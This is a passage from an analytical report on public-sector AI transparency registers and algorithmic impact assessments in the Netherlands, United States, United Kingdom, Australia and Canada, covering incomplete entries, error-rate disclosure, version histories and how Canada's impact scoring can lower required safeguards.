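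The Dutch register has since become much fuller. In Das and Guha's 2026 data, Dutch records have about 84 percent of fields completed, compared with 45 percent in Janssen's. The figures are not directly comparable, because Das and Guha merged related columns, and a merged field is less likely to be empty. The form has probably changed too. Janssen's list of fields includes one for appeal procedures, which Das and Guha did not find in the Dutch data three years later. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from asking agencies for less information.

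The American inventory has the lowest completion rate of the 16 sources, at 54.9 percent, but it also has the longest form, with 21 of the 23 common fields. Singapore's records are 100 percent complete and have eight fields. The average number of completed fields per record is therefore:

- United States: 21 × 0.549 ≈ 11.5;
- Singapore: 8 × 1.00 = 8.

By this measure, a typical American entry contains more information than a complete Singaporean one. Some blank fields in American entries are also harmless, since a tool that sorts telescope images needs no appeal procedure. But Das and Guha single out the appeals field as one that agencies often leave empty, and an average over all uses cannot show how many of those blanks are for systems that affect people.

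British records are nearly 100 percent complete on the fields that Das and Guha could compare, but a completed field can still contain a poor answer. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service said it would assess over the following year whether existing records achieve its original aims.

Blank fields are most troublesome when they could mean several things, as with the empty impact assessment field for the Dutch pedestrian-zone cameras. Peljto and colleagues found the same problem on a German federal platform, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten, where the fields for data protection impact assessments were empty, without explanation, for every system they analysed. They cite a survey of registers in the European Union that recommends that agencies justify missing information. Even a choice between "not applicable", "not done" and "withheld", with a reason, would let an outsider tell a harmless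 blank from a failure to assess the system.

### Australia's transparency statements

Australia has no open register of federal AI systems. Instead, most federal agencies have had to publish an AI transparency statement since February 2025, under a standard written by the Digital Transformation Agency. Each statement covers a whole agency and need not mention particular systems.

Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, looked for the statements six months after the deadline. There was no public list of statements or of the agencies that had to publish one, and few agencies linked to theirs from the main menu of their website, as the standard recommends. The Digital Transformation Agency later gave the researchers a list of 92 bodies that, in its view, had to comply and had done so. One of them had stopped operating in 2014. The researchers could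 not find statements for 30 other bodies that the policy might cover.

Statements are easier to find now that the Digital Transformation Agency has a central page of links, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, last updated in March 2026. However, the agency says on the page that it does not validate individual statements, and their content was a larger problem than the difficulty of finding them.

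Weatherall and colleagues collected 110 statements, and one member of the team read each statement. In five cases they could not tell whether the agency used AI. The eSafety Commissioner's office, for example, wrote that it "may employ AI across various corporate and enabling functions". The federal police described exploring ways to "enrich data", which could mean removing noise from a recording or predicting who will offend. Fourteen statements did not address human oversight, and seven of those came from agencies that use AI.

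Another 19 statements repeated or paraphrased the standard. The Treasury, for instance, rules out any use of AI that directly reaches the public, or significantly affects them, without human intervention. This could be true because the public never encounters the Treasury's AI, because its effects are minor, or because its effects are major but an official is involved somewhere. The Treasury complied with the standard, which combines these possibilities in one requirement. Weatherall and colleagues recommend separate answers on whether the public interacts with the AI, whether it significantly affects people, and whether any decisions are made without human involvement. This seems clearly right, and it would not require agencies to reveal anything sensitive.

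The same standard also produced some good statements, so agencies can evidently be more specific if they want to. IP Australia, which handles patents and trade marks, describes a use of AI in detail, and the Australian Research Council gives the name, telephone number and email address of the official responsible for AI.

A statement can also be accurate about AI and still mislead a reader about automation. Australia's information commissioner reviewed how agencies disclose automated decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that one regulator stated that it does not use AI without human oversight, while other evidence established that its online portal calculates fees automatically. Both may be true if the calculation follows fixed rules. The Australian Taxation Office, for example, does not count rule-based analytics as AI. But someone charged the wrong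 fee wants to know whether a computer set it, and the type of software makes little difference. Information Age's *Govt agencies fall short on automation transparency* reports that four agencies in the same review disclosed automated decision-making but were "not clear about how they used it".

### Error rates and human review

The most useful thing an entry could add is how often the system is wrong, but the agency may not know. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* examined a Dutch municipality's use of Avola, software that applies legal rules automatically. The register entry recorded only that the municipality had carried out two assessments. In one of them, officials had to name the measures of error they used. They answered that errors happen but "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it", though they could not know that errors were marginal without counting them.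 The researchers attributed the answer to a lack of expertise or resources.

A single accuracy figure would not be enough either. Suppose a benefits office runs a fraud tool on 10,000 applications, of which 100 are fraudulent. The tool flags 80 of the 100, and it also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 honest applications, which is 495. Then:

- the tool is right about (80 + 9,405) / 10,000 ≈ 95 percent of applications;
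- 495 / 575 ≈ 86 percent of the applications it flags are honest;
- it misses 20 / 100 = 20 percent of the fraud.

The office could truthfully write "95 percent accurate" in the register, even though about 86 percent of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. The second figure is the one that matters to someone who has received a letter about suspected fraud.

Descriptions of human review have a similar problem. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 statements and found that social services agencies routinely promise that a human makes the final decision. The statements generally lack detail on how staff review decisions or how often they intervene. Janssen noticed the same problem in the Dutch register, where an official who supposedly checks every parking fine might accept them all.

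An outsider needs both figures to tell whether staff review flags carefully or approve them automatically. In the benefits office, staff who investigate each flag properly should reject about 86 percent of them. If they reject only 10 percent, they are probably penalising honest people.

To obtain these figures, the office would have to investigate a random sample of applications, including some that the tool did not flag. That costs money and would be excessive for a tool that drafts meeting notes, but it is hard to see how the office could justify using a tool that can stop someone's benefits without checking it this way. An auditor would know where to start even from an entry that read "error rate not measured".

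### What agencies could publish without harm

One reason agencies keep entries general is that people could game a system if they knew how it worked. In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), two officials of the Dutch consumer and markets authority explain that full disclosure of some algorithms could undermine the authority's supervision of companies. The authority, which had 15 algorithms in the register at the time, describes how the sensitive ones work technically but leaves out details of sources and specific methods. The officials say the authority withholds nothing that, by its own criteria, the public should know.

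This is a reasonable argument for withholding some details, but it doesn't apply to most of the information missing from registers.

| Missing information | Could publishing it do harm? |
|---|---|
| How to object | No |
| Which groups the system affects, and how many cases a year | Rarely, outside covert investigations |
| Share of flagged cases that prove unfounded | Very little; it does not reveal what triggers a flag |
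| How often staff reject the system's output | Very little, for the same reason |
| Supplier's name | Usually not; for security software, the exact product could help an attacker |
| Origin of the training data | Sometimes; a general description would usually be safe |
| What the system tends to miss | Yes, if it detects fraud, weapons or intrusions |
| Risk factors, weights and thresholds | Yes, if people can change their behaviour to avoid a flag |

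Missed detections and false alarms need to be considered separately here. Publishing how often an airport scanner misses a particular type of knife would help someone who wants to smuggle one aboard. Publishing the share of alarms that turn out to be harmless would not help a smuggler, but passengers and auditors would learn a good deal from it. Likewise, the benefits office could publish the 86 percent without publishing the 20 percent. A high rate of false alarms may embarrass an agency, but disclosing it does not create a security risk.

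Security is a stronger argument for vague entries on some tools than on others. Canada's register includes Darktrace, a vendor's system used by the grain commission, and an automated system for detecting prohibited items in air transport. Their entries contain few details about data or users, and *Bureaucratic Silences* accepts that some of the vagueness may be intentional. But publishing an appeals route or a count of false alarms would not expose either system to attack.

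Commercial secrecy can justify withholding a vendor's source code or model design. It is a weaker reason to withhold the vendor's name, since Canada routinely publishes vendors' names. An error rate that an agency measures on its own cases does not reveal how the product works. The vendor may still object, because competitors could use a poor result against it, and the contract may forbid publication. The agency can reserve the right to publish its own test results before it signs the contract, since it would be in a much worse position to ask afterwards.

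Some officials also defend general descriptions as suitable for lay readers. When 55 Australian agencies met the first deadline, Lucy Poole of the Digital Transformation Agency said they had needed to give only "an overview of their intended AI use", according to Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test*. She expected the statements to build public trust. An overview could be the right choice if it were easier to understand than a detailed account.

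Pan and colleagues' results suggest that the statements are hard for the public to read. The median statement has 498 words, compared with 4,379 for the privacy policies of popular mobile apps, but both require roughly a college student's reading level. They also used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to score the statements against the government's own advice on plain language. None of the 101 statements met the standard for using simple words, and only 5 percent met the standard for avoiding jargon. A human expert checked only ten of the scores, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the reading-level formula does not depend on the model. The Dutch register had the same weakness in 2023, when only a third of the longer texts that Janssen tested were readable enough for the average citizen.

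These texts therefore leave out detail and are still not plain. Specific facts are often easier to understand than general assurances. "Staff check every case, and last year they rejected 400 of the tool's 500 warnings" is simpler than a sentence about human-in-the-loop governance. Technical material can go in a separate layer, as in the two British tiers. Das and Guha similarly propose a small core that every register shares, with modules on subjects such as data, risk, evaluation and appeals. In the benefits office's entry, claimants could read in the core that most people the tool flags have done nothing wrong and where to send an objection, and auditors could find the test results in a module.

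## Whether entries are kept up to date

Suppose the benefits office installs a new version of its fraud tool that wrongly flags far fewer people, but nobody updates the register. Claimants would still read that most flags are unfounded. If the new version were worse, they would not learn that from the old entry. In either case, readers would have no warning, because an out-of-date entry looks the same as a current one.

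Updating the entry creates a different problem if the new text simply replaces the old. A claimant whose benefit stopped in March may appeal in October, and she needs a description of the tool that the office was using in March. A register therefore has to preserve its past as well as keep up with the present. That takes five things:

- a permanent identifier, so that readers can recognise a system after the agency renames it;
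- a version history, with the earlier text and the date of each change;
- a date of last review, which shows whether an official has recently confirmed the entry;
- a trigger for revision, meaning a rule on which changes to a system oblige the agency to edit its entry;
- a record of retired systems, since people may still be living with decisions that those systems influenced.

Peljto and colleagues describe a proposal for a German register that would time-stamp every piece of data and keep all versions. The proposal calls this "bitemporal", a database term for storing both when a fact was true and when someone recorded it. A claimant needs to know when the fact was true, but registers usually show only when it was recorded. Peljto and colleagues could not tell from outside whether agencies update their entries on the two existing German platforms every few months, or even after a substantial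 change.

### Matching entries across three American inventories

Das and colleagues followed the same AI uses through the American inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Identifiers should have made this easy, but none of the researchers' links between entries came from one. The format changed between 2023 and 2025, the 2024 public file had no identifier column, and 704 of the 3,611 entries in the 2025 file had no identifier. FedScoop also reports that some agencies do not maintain the identifiers they are required to have.

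They matched entries mainly by title instead. A program first linked entries from the same agency whose titles matched, using the bureau to separate duplicates. It also linked entries where one long title began with the other. It then scored the remaining pairs for similarity, with the title counting for 72 percent of the score, the description for 20 percent and the bureau for 8 percent. The first author checked every pair above a threshold. Scores alone would not have been enough to identify matches. For example, "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" scored 0.51 and were a match, while the "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and the "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" scored 0.48 and were not.

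| Releases | Uses linked | Share of the earliest release |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 254 | 36% of 710 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1,332 | 62% of 2,133 |
| All three | 150 | 21% of 710 |

The links look reliable. Of the 1,332 links between 2024 and 2025, 1,162 came from the title rules and only 170 from the scored pairs. The researchers also matched 2023 entries directly to 2025 entries, and these matches agreed with 143 of the 150 three-year chains and contradicted one.

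A bigger concern is that 801 of the 2024 entries have no identifiable successor in the 2025 inventory, although agencies are supposed to keep even a discontinued use in the inventory for a further year. Some of the 801 had probably already been kept for that extra year, and some may have moved to the separate file for common commercial uses. Outsiders cannot tell which of the others continue in another form and which agencies dropped. The uses that could be followed from one year to the next probably have the most consistent entries, so the researchers' results may understate how much descriptions change.

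### How descriptions changed

Das and colleagues call the inventories "palimpsestic", after manuscripts scraped clean and written over. An answer about a system can disappear because OMB removed the question, the agency reclassified the use so that the question no longer applied, the agency left the field blank, or the system changed. Only the last is a change in what the government does with AI, but the latest inventory looks the same in all four cases.

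OMB changed the questions a great deal from year to year. The public files had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. In 2024 agencies had to say whether documentation such as performance metrics was available for review, and only 17.2 percent of entries reported complete documentation. OMB dropped that question in 2025, along with one about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement.

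Other revisions at least partly improved the record. The share of entries with a blank answer about who developed the system fell from about one in five to under 3 percent. The share naming an AI technique rose from 44.4 percent in 2023 to 99.3 percent in 2025, after OMB replaced free text with a fixed list. But one option on that list, "classical machine learning", is less informative than the specific methods, such as regression, that some agencies had named in 2023.

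Of the 272 linked uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were no longer in the equivalent high-impact category in 2025, so agencies no longer had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for them. Agencies moved 16 of the 44 to a category for uses that are presumed high-impact but that the agency has determined are not, which requires a written justification. They moved the other 28 to "not high-impact", which requires no written justification, and gave no reason for 18 of them.

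Required justifications did not always explain an entry's label. All 32 Justice Department entries in the presumed category gave the same one-sentence justification, which restates OMB's definition. One of them, LexisNexis Accurint, went from rights-impacting to not high-impact, although the descriptions of its outputs were identical in both years. The new label may be correct, since OMB had changed the criteria, but the entry does not explain why this tool falls outside them. Several agencies removed more high-impact labels from their inventories around a compliance deadline in April 2026.

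### The Department of Veterans Affairs

To separate blank answers from changes in the rules, Das and colleagues also compared only the questions that agencies had to answer about a use in both years. On four such questions, the Justice Department supplied 89 percent of the new answers in 2025, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 84 percent of the answers that disappeared. Justice left the question about personally identifiable information blank in every 2024 entry where an answer was required, but left none blank in 2025. VA answered the question for nearly all its uses in 2024 but left it blank for all 159 in 2025.

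The 2025 entry for the Care Assessment Needs Score, a VA tool that uses patients' records, left blank three fields that were filled in the 2024 entry, without any indication that the tool had changed. The 2024 entry listed the tool's data, including medical conditions, laboratory results, medications and social history. It named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as features of the model, and stated that the tool did not involve personally identifiable information. With these details, an outsider could have asked why race was a feature, or how a tool built on medical histories avoided identifiable data.

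Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that VA might be protecting veterans as carefully as before and have chosen to publish less, but that the missing detail gave her "a lot less confidence" that it was. Das and colleagues cite later news reports that VA filled in its blank answers on risk management for most uses after the April deadline. But OMB's consolidated file does not distinguish a late answer from one that an agency has withdrawn.

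Some changes to existing answers matter more than answers left blank. The Department of Homeland Security's Hurricane Score can lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for an individual. In its 2024 entry, the department listed false positives and bias as sources of error and reported an established process for contesting an outcome. In the 2025 entry, it listed only false positives, no longer listed country of origin among the demographic features, and stated that the law precluded an appeal. The department may have corrected an earlier mistake, changed the tool or changed its legal view, but it did not explain any of the revisions. Someone reading only the 2025 entry would not know that the department had previously reported a way to contest outcomes.

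This study can show that descriptions changed, but seldom why, because it relies on what agencies published and did not observe their practices. It also has the least evidence on the governance questions. Only 26 linked uses had to report on impact assessments in both years, and nine of those no longer had an answer in the second year. That proportion is worrying, but there are too few cases to generalise from.

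### Systems that agencies have retired

The share of retired entries in the 2025 inventory, about 9 percent, understates how often AI projects end, because so many of its entries are new. Of the 1,332 uses that Das and colleagues followed from 2024, agencies had marked 258, or 19 percent, as retired by 2025. These included 128 of the 543 uses in development or acquisition in 2024, and 80 of the 584 in operation. Three uses that were retired in 2024 were back in pilot or operation a year later.

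American agencies can delete a retired use from the inventory after listing it for one more year. The older files remain online, so someone contesting an old decision can still look for the system there if they know which year to search and what the agency called the system then.

Dutch agencies do not have to list algorithms they have retired. In 2023 the health inspectorate was preparing to register a risk model for nursing and care, but it stopped using the model before registering it. The health minister told the Tweede Kamer, the House of Representatives, in the 2024–2025 session that the register's guidelines no longer required the inspectorate to publish the model. An agency can therefore avoid describing a system by delaying registration until the system is out of use, as with the student-grant algorithm at DUO. The exemption saves officials some work, but institutions that the inspectorate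 selected using the model may still want to know how it worked.

### An outsider's version history in Australia

Readers can keep a version history themselves if the agency doesn't. The APS (Australian Public Service) AI Tracker saves copies of Australian agencies' AI transparency statements. It dates each change it finds, shows the words that changed, and uses a language model to summarise the differences.

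The APS AI Tracker page *Department of Social Services* records three substantial changes in 2026. On 26 February the tracker found a much longer statement, which named the department's AI tools and promised approved performance indicators for every AI use. The department had also dropped a commitment to make efforts to protect the public from negative impacts. By 23 July it had removed the section promising indicators. On 10 September, one day after the date on the statement, the tracker logged a new tool that converts handwritten applications to the National Redress Scheme into text. Poor handwriting recognition could affect an applicant, so this use is worth disclosing promptly. The department also stated that staff check the text against the original.

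The second example shows a weakness of the method: the tracker's dates record when it detected a change, which may be well after the change happened. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs* reports that on 28 August 2026 the tracker found that the department had replaced its February 2025 statement with one dated March 2026. The new version added a commitment that no AI system takes actions affecting individuals without human review, and removed a section defining AI. The department could have posted the statement late, or the tracker could have detected it late, since it had captured the page only three times since November 2025.

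The tracker's summaries also need checking. Its list of current commitments for Social Services still includes the performance indicators, although its log records that the section on them was removed. Either the commitment still appears elsewhere in the statement or the language model's summary is wrong. Readers can find out which by checking the saved text, which is more valuable than the summaries.

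The tracker also marks wording that several agencies share. For Home Affairs, it labels the introductory paragraphs about government policy as template language, so readers can skip to what is specific to the department. It also records the size of edits. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources* shows several small edits over nine months, then an addition of 5,747 characters on 25 August 2026. But Australian statements describe whole agencies, so even a complete history of them would not show when a particular system changed.

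### British and Dutch update rules

The British scheme had some of the features needed to keep entries up to date early on. Under *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* (2021), each record received a unique identifier on publication and included its completion date. In guidance on the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the government recommended that teams review their records every few months. It promised to archive earlier dated versions and told teams they could get in touch to update the record of a tool no longer in use.

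The government revised *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) in May 2025. The public update note is dated but reads only "Guidance for public sector bodies updated", so readers cannot tell from it what changed.

The Dutch rules are looser. MinBZK's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), the interior ministry's instructions for the register, includes fields for a system's status, start date and end date, but not for the date of its last review, and sets no interval for reviews. The ministry removed a national identifier from the form, and the website doesn't display the internal identifiers that agencies can enter. Since May 2024 the software has stored a version each time an official saves a description, so that editors can restore earlier text, according to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024). The register could therefore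 probably offer the public a version history with little extra work.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Required, but often missing | Part of the 2021 standard | Not displayed |
| Earlier versions | Yearly files without reliable links | Dated versions in an archive | Stored for editors |
| Review | Yearly | Every few months, as a recommendation | No set interval |
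| Retired systems | Listed for one further year | Records stay in the archive | Listing is optional |

There is little evidence on whether agencies follow these rules. One entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Publish legal obligations*, covers software that publishes permit applications and decisions. In May 2026 it was still marked as in use and had last been edited in February 2024. The entry may well be accurate, since simple publishing software can run for years without changing, but without a review date readers cannot tell whether the software has stayed the same or the agency has neglected the entry.

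Interviews suggest that neglect is common enough to worry about. In *AI Registers for Public Organizations*, Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) presented research on Dutch registers that included 20 interviews with managers, oversight authorities and watchdogs, and a separate study of six organisations. They found that organisations varied in how much attention they gave to maintenance, the last of six steps in running a register. One interviewee said that organisations want a register but lack the means and commitment to maintain it, so it becomes "a kind of token gesture". These 2023 interviews do not measure how common neglect is, but they fit the incentives, because correcting an entry does not increase the total that a ministry reports to parliament, as adding one does.

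The Dutch health ministry memo *Planning en voortgang Algoritmeregister impactvolle algoritmen* uses "up to date" in a different sense, to describe the ministries' 2025 target of registering at least their high-risk algorithms. A ministry could meet that target without reviewing its entries after registering them.

### Yearly filing or revision after a change

A yearly deadline lets outsiders see whether an agency has filed on time, and it makes officials look at each entry at least once a year. But if changes to systems are spread evenly over the year, an entry will be wrong for six months on average before the next filing corrects it. Publication can add to the delay. The US government moved the deadline for its 2025 inventories from 2 December 2025 to 28 January 2026 because of a government shutdown, and the consolidated file followed in April.

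Some agencies correct their own pages between filings. The Department of Homeland Security marked four uses as retired in July 2026, including the Hurricane Score. Anyone relying on OMB's April file would still have thought the tool was current, so interim corrections help only if they also reach the central register.

Revising an entry when the system changes is faster in principle, but it depends on an official noticing the change and deciding that it matters. Suppliers often replace the model inside a product, sometimes without the agency's knowledge. Officials also need to know which changes count. A new data source, a lower threshold for flagging people, a different group of people affected or the removal of a human check should require a revision, but a new screen layout should not. If an agency makes no revisions for two years, an outsider cannot tell whether it had nothing to report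 or ignored the rule.

Scheduled reviews and updates prompted by changes work better together. Australia's industry department already promises to review its statement at least once a year and to update it when the department's use of AI changes. In a register of individual systems, the yearly review could be very short. For the Dutch permit software, an official would only need to add a date and the words "no change".

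## How an impact assessment works

An agency should do an impact assessment before it buys an algorithm and puts it to use. A fraud tool that is already connected to the agency's payment system, for example, is much harder to change than a register entry. Canada's assessment is the easiest to examine, because the government publishes the questions, the scoring rules and the duties that follow from a score. The United States requires a written assessment without a score, and the Netherlands has a guide for a group discussion.

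### Who completes the Canadian assessment, and when

Canada's questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, covers systems that make or support administrative decisions. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines administrative decisions as those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A tool that only advises an official on such a decision therefore needs an assessment, but a tool in a test environment does not.

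The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the process. The Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, maintains the questionnaire, and the department that wants the system completes it:

1. At the start of the design phase, the project team answers the questions. The result tells the team which safeguards to plan for.
2. The team must consult the department's lawyers, starting at the concept stage. It should also consult privacy officials and specialists in diversity.
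3. Before the system goes into use, the team answers the questions again, to check that the result fits the system it actually built. The department publishes this version.
4. The department reviews the assessment on a schedule of its own choosing, and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

Some questions change between the first and second rounds. Under the Government of Canada's revised questionnaire, *Modification du texte de l'outil d'évaluation de l'incidence algorithmique* (2025), a team states at the design stage whether it will compare the system's performance for clients of different ages, races and genders. At the implementation stage, the team states whether it did so, whether it found differences and whether they are justified. A reader with both versions could check whether the team made the comparison it had planned, but departments only have to publish the final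 version.

The Secretariat oversees compliance, and departments should be ready to produce evidence on request. But the process relies on self-assessment, as the World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, points out.

### The questions and their points

The 65 risk questions cover six areas and are worth up to 169 points.

| Area | Examples of what the department reports | Questions | Maximum points |
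|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Whether it serves disadvantaged groups, whether it needs new legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Who developed and configured it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning in use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision, such as a permit or a benefit | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
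| Data | Use of personal information, security classification | 16 | 55 |

A published assessment shows how answers become points. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers a prototype AI assistant for staff working through a backlog of federal employees' pay problems. In the version of the questionnaire the department used, the prototype received three points because the clients were particularly vulnerable, four because the assistant made assessments that require judgement, and two for a moderate effect on health and well-being. It received another four because it would connect to other IT systems. Such connections can spread errors and expose data, but it is debatable whether they should count for twice as much as a moderate effect on people's health and well-being.

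Because the points are added up, severe effects on people do not guarantee a high impact level. A system that scored the maximum in the impact and decision areas and nothing in the other four would have 60 points, about 36 percent of the maximum, which the government classes as moderate impact. Any real system would score some points in the other four areas, but this one would need 27 points from them to count as high-impact.

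The rule for unknown answers also lowers scores. If a team does not know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the fewest points. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since the team gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But it can understate risk, since a team that does not know how long the effects of a wrong decision would last must choose the shortest period. Giving unknown risks the highest score instead would encourage teams to find the answers.

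Another 41 questions cover mitigation and are worth up to 77 points. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024), a draft of the revised questions, includes questions on whether teams have a documented process for testing data for bias, whether they record every recommendation the system makes, and whether they log the cases in which staff overrule it.

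Consultation accounts for 10 of the 77 mitigation points, a larger share than in an older version of the tool, in which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gave it 2 of 46. But a department needs only 62 points to have its risk score reduced, and it can earn up to 67 without consulting anyone.

### From points to duties

The calculation has three steps:

- Add up the risk points to get the raw score, R, and the mitigation points to get M.
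- If M is less than 80 percent of 77 (that is, less than 61.6), the current score is R. If M is 61.6 or more, the current score is 0.85 × R.
- Divide the current score by 169 to get a percentage, which determines the level.

The duties in the table come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
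|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little to none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice wherever clients use the service | Notice, plus published documentation of the system | As level III |
| Explanation | Published, for common results | To the client, with every refusal or regulatory action | As level II | As level II |
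| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | As level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias before launch, monitoring outcomes and telling clients how to challenge a decision. The duties increase most between levels II and III. A level II system may refuse someone a benefit without an official looking at the case, but a level III system may not.

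The peer reviewer is an expert from outside the project, who can be an academic, a researcher at a non-governmental organisation, a contractor or an official from another government institution. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department that commissions the review selects the reviewers. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use. Under the 2023 text, it could instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

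The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed stronger safeguards at the lower levels. Level I systems would also need a notice, staff would be able to override decisions at levels I and II, and an assistant deputy minister would have to approve systems at both levels. The proposal also dropped the journal option. At least some of it seems to have taken effect, because the Secretariat's 2026 instructions include the proposed duty to approve updated assessments. If the rest did too, a system that drops a level loses fewer safeguards than the table suggests, but the requirement that a human make the final decision would still begin at level III.

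### How one point can remove a duty

Suppose a Canadian benefits office plans a tool that can refuse applications. Its raw score is 88 and its mitigation score is 61:

- 61 / 77 ≈ 79.2 percent, so there is no deduction;
- 88 / 169 ≈ 52.1 percent, which is level III.

An official must therefore make the final decision on each application, and the deputy head must approve the tool. Now suppose the office documents one more safeguard and gains a single mitigation point:

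- 62 / 77 ≈ 80.5 percent, so the current score is 0.85 × 88 = 74.8;
- 74.8 / 169 ≈ 44.3 percent, which is level II.

The tool may now refuse applications on its own, without the deputy head's approval. The extra point could come from a better process for handling outdated data, which is useful but does not help an applicant whom the tool wrongly refuses for another reason.

Changing one risk answer can have the same effect. If the office decides that the tool does not exercise judgement, and the question is worth four points as it was for the pay assistant, the raw score falls to 84, or 49.7 percent, which is also level II. Reasonable people could disagree about this answer. The pay assistant's team answered that the assistant made assessments requiring judgement, but also stated that no decisions would be automated.

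The deduction for mitigation lowers the level only for some raw scores:

- 44 to 49, where a system drops from level II to level I and no longer needs peer review;
- 87 to 99, where it drops from level III to level II and no longer needs a human to make the final decision;
- 129 to 149, where it drops from level IV to level III and no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval.

These are 40 of the 170 whole-number scores from 0 to 169, or about a quarter, although real systems are not spread evenly over the range. The pay assistant's mitigation score of 37 just cleared the older tool's cut-off of 36.8, and the deduction reduced its score from 54 to 46. This did not change its level, because the maximum was then 126 and both scores were within level II.

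Cutting the whole raw score by 15 percent is a crude way to reward safeguards, though it makes sense to reward them. Under the Secretariat's own rule, carrying out the duties attached to a level does not change the level, so it is hard to see why safeguards reported in the questionnaire should be able to cancel those duties. A simple remedy would be to calculate the level from the raw score and publish the mitigation score beside it.

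Raw scores from different years are not comparable, because the maximum score has changed. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps officials manage benefit claims, a raw score of 30 put the tool at level I. The Government of Canada published a lower raw score, 27, for another claims tool but placed it at level II. The second assessment probably used a version of the questionnaire with a lower maximum, so readers need to know the version behind each score to compare them.

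The Canadian method has faults, but its answers and formula are public, so outsiders can dispute an answer, recalculate the score and show which duty the department avoided.

### The American assessment

In April 2025, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 made an impact assessment one of the minimum practices for high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before deployment, the agency must document:

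1. the purpose of the AI and its expected benefit;
2. the quality of the data and whether the model is suitable;
3. possible effects on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties;
4. when and how the agency will reassess the use;
5. the costs;
6. the findings of a reviewer in the agency who did not work on the AI;
7. the acceptance of the risk, with the signature of the official who accepts it.

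Unlike a score, the signature identifies someone an inspector or a congressional committee can question if the AI later harms people.

A Canadian department completes the questionnaire to find out how risky its system is, so it publishes its answers even for a level I system. An American agency, by contrast, first decides whether a use is high-impact and writes an assessment only if it is. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish these assessments, so an outsider may learn from the inventory that an assessment exists but usually cannot read the agency's reasoning.

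### The Dutch assessment

Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA), a human rights assessment for algorithms, for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. A group discusses a series of questions and records its answers and reasons, without assigning points or levels. The group might include the project leader, a lawyer, a data specialist and an official who knows the work. Three parts cover why the organisation wants an algorithm, which data and techniques it will use, and how staff will act on the output.

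The fourth part concerns fundamental rights. For the fraud tool that wrongly flags many honest applicants, the discussion might go as follows:

1. **Rights affected.** The tool affects privacy and equal treatment, at least.
2. **Specific law.** Data protection law applies, and so may rules on benefits.
3. **Seriousness.** About 86 percent of the people the tool flags are honest, and an investigation that delays their payments could leave them unable to pay rent.
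4. **Aim.** The office wants to recover money lost to fraud.
5. **Effectiveness.** The tool finds 80 of every 100 fraudulent applications.
6. **Necessity.** The group asks whether random checks or a clearer application form would achieve the aim with less harm.
7. **Proportionality.** The group decides whether the money recovered justifies what happens to honest applicants.

At either of the last two steps, the group can conclude that the office should not use the tool. A Canadian score cannot lead to that conclusion, because a higher score adds safeguards and, at level IV, leaves the decision to ministers. The autumn 2024 draft of the Canadian questionnaire included a question about whether a system's effectiveness outweighs its possible impacts, but the government left it out of the spring 2025 text.

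A discussion also removes the temptation to adjust answers to stay below a threshold. But the result depends heavily on who takes part. A group made up only of people who want the project may find it proportionate, and outsiders cannot check the result by recalculating it. The group's conclusions also don't trigger duties automatically, as a Canadian impact level does. The IAMA seems better for deciding whether to build a system, and the Canadian questionnaire for making sure that at least some safeguards apply. The EU's AI Act has since created a separate fundamental rights assessment for certain high-risk systems.

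### What assessments can change inside an organisation

Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, identifies two purposes of impact assessments in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). One is to make an organisation consider social effects early, while it can still change the design to reduce them. The other is to record decisions and tests so that policymakers can learn from them.

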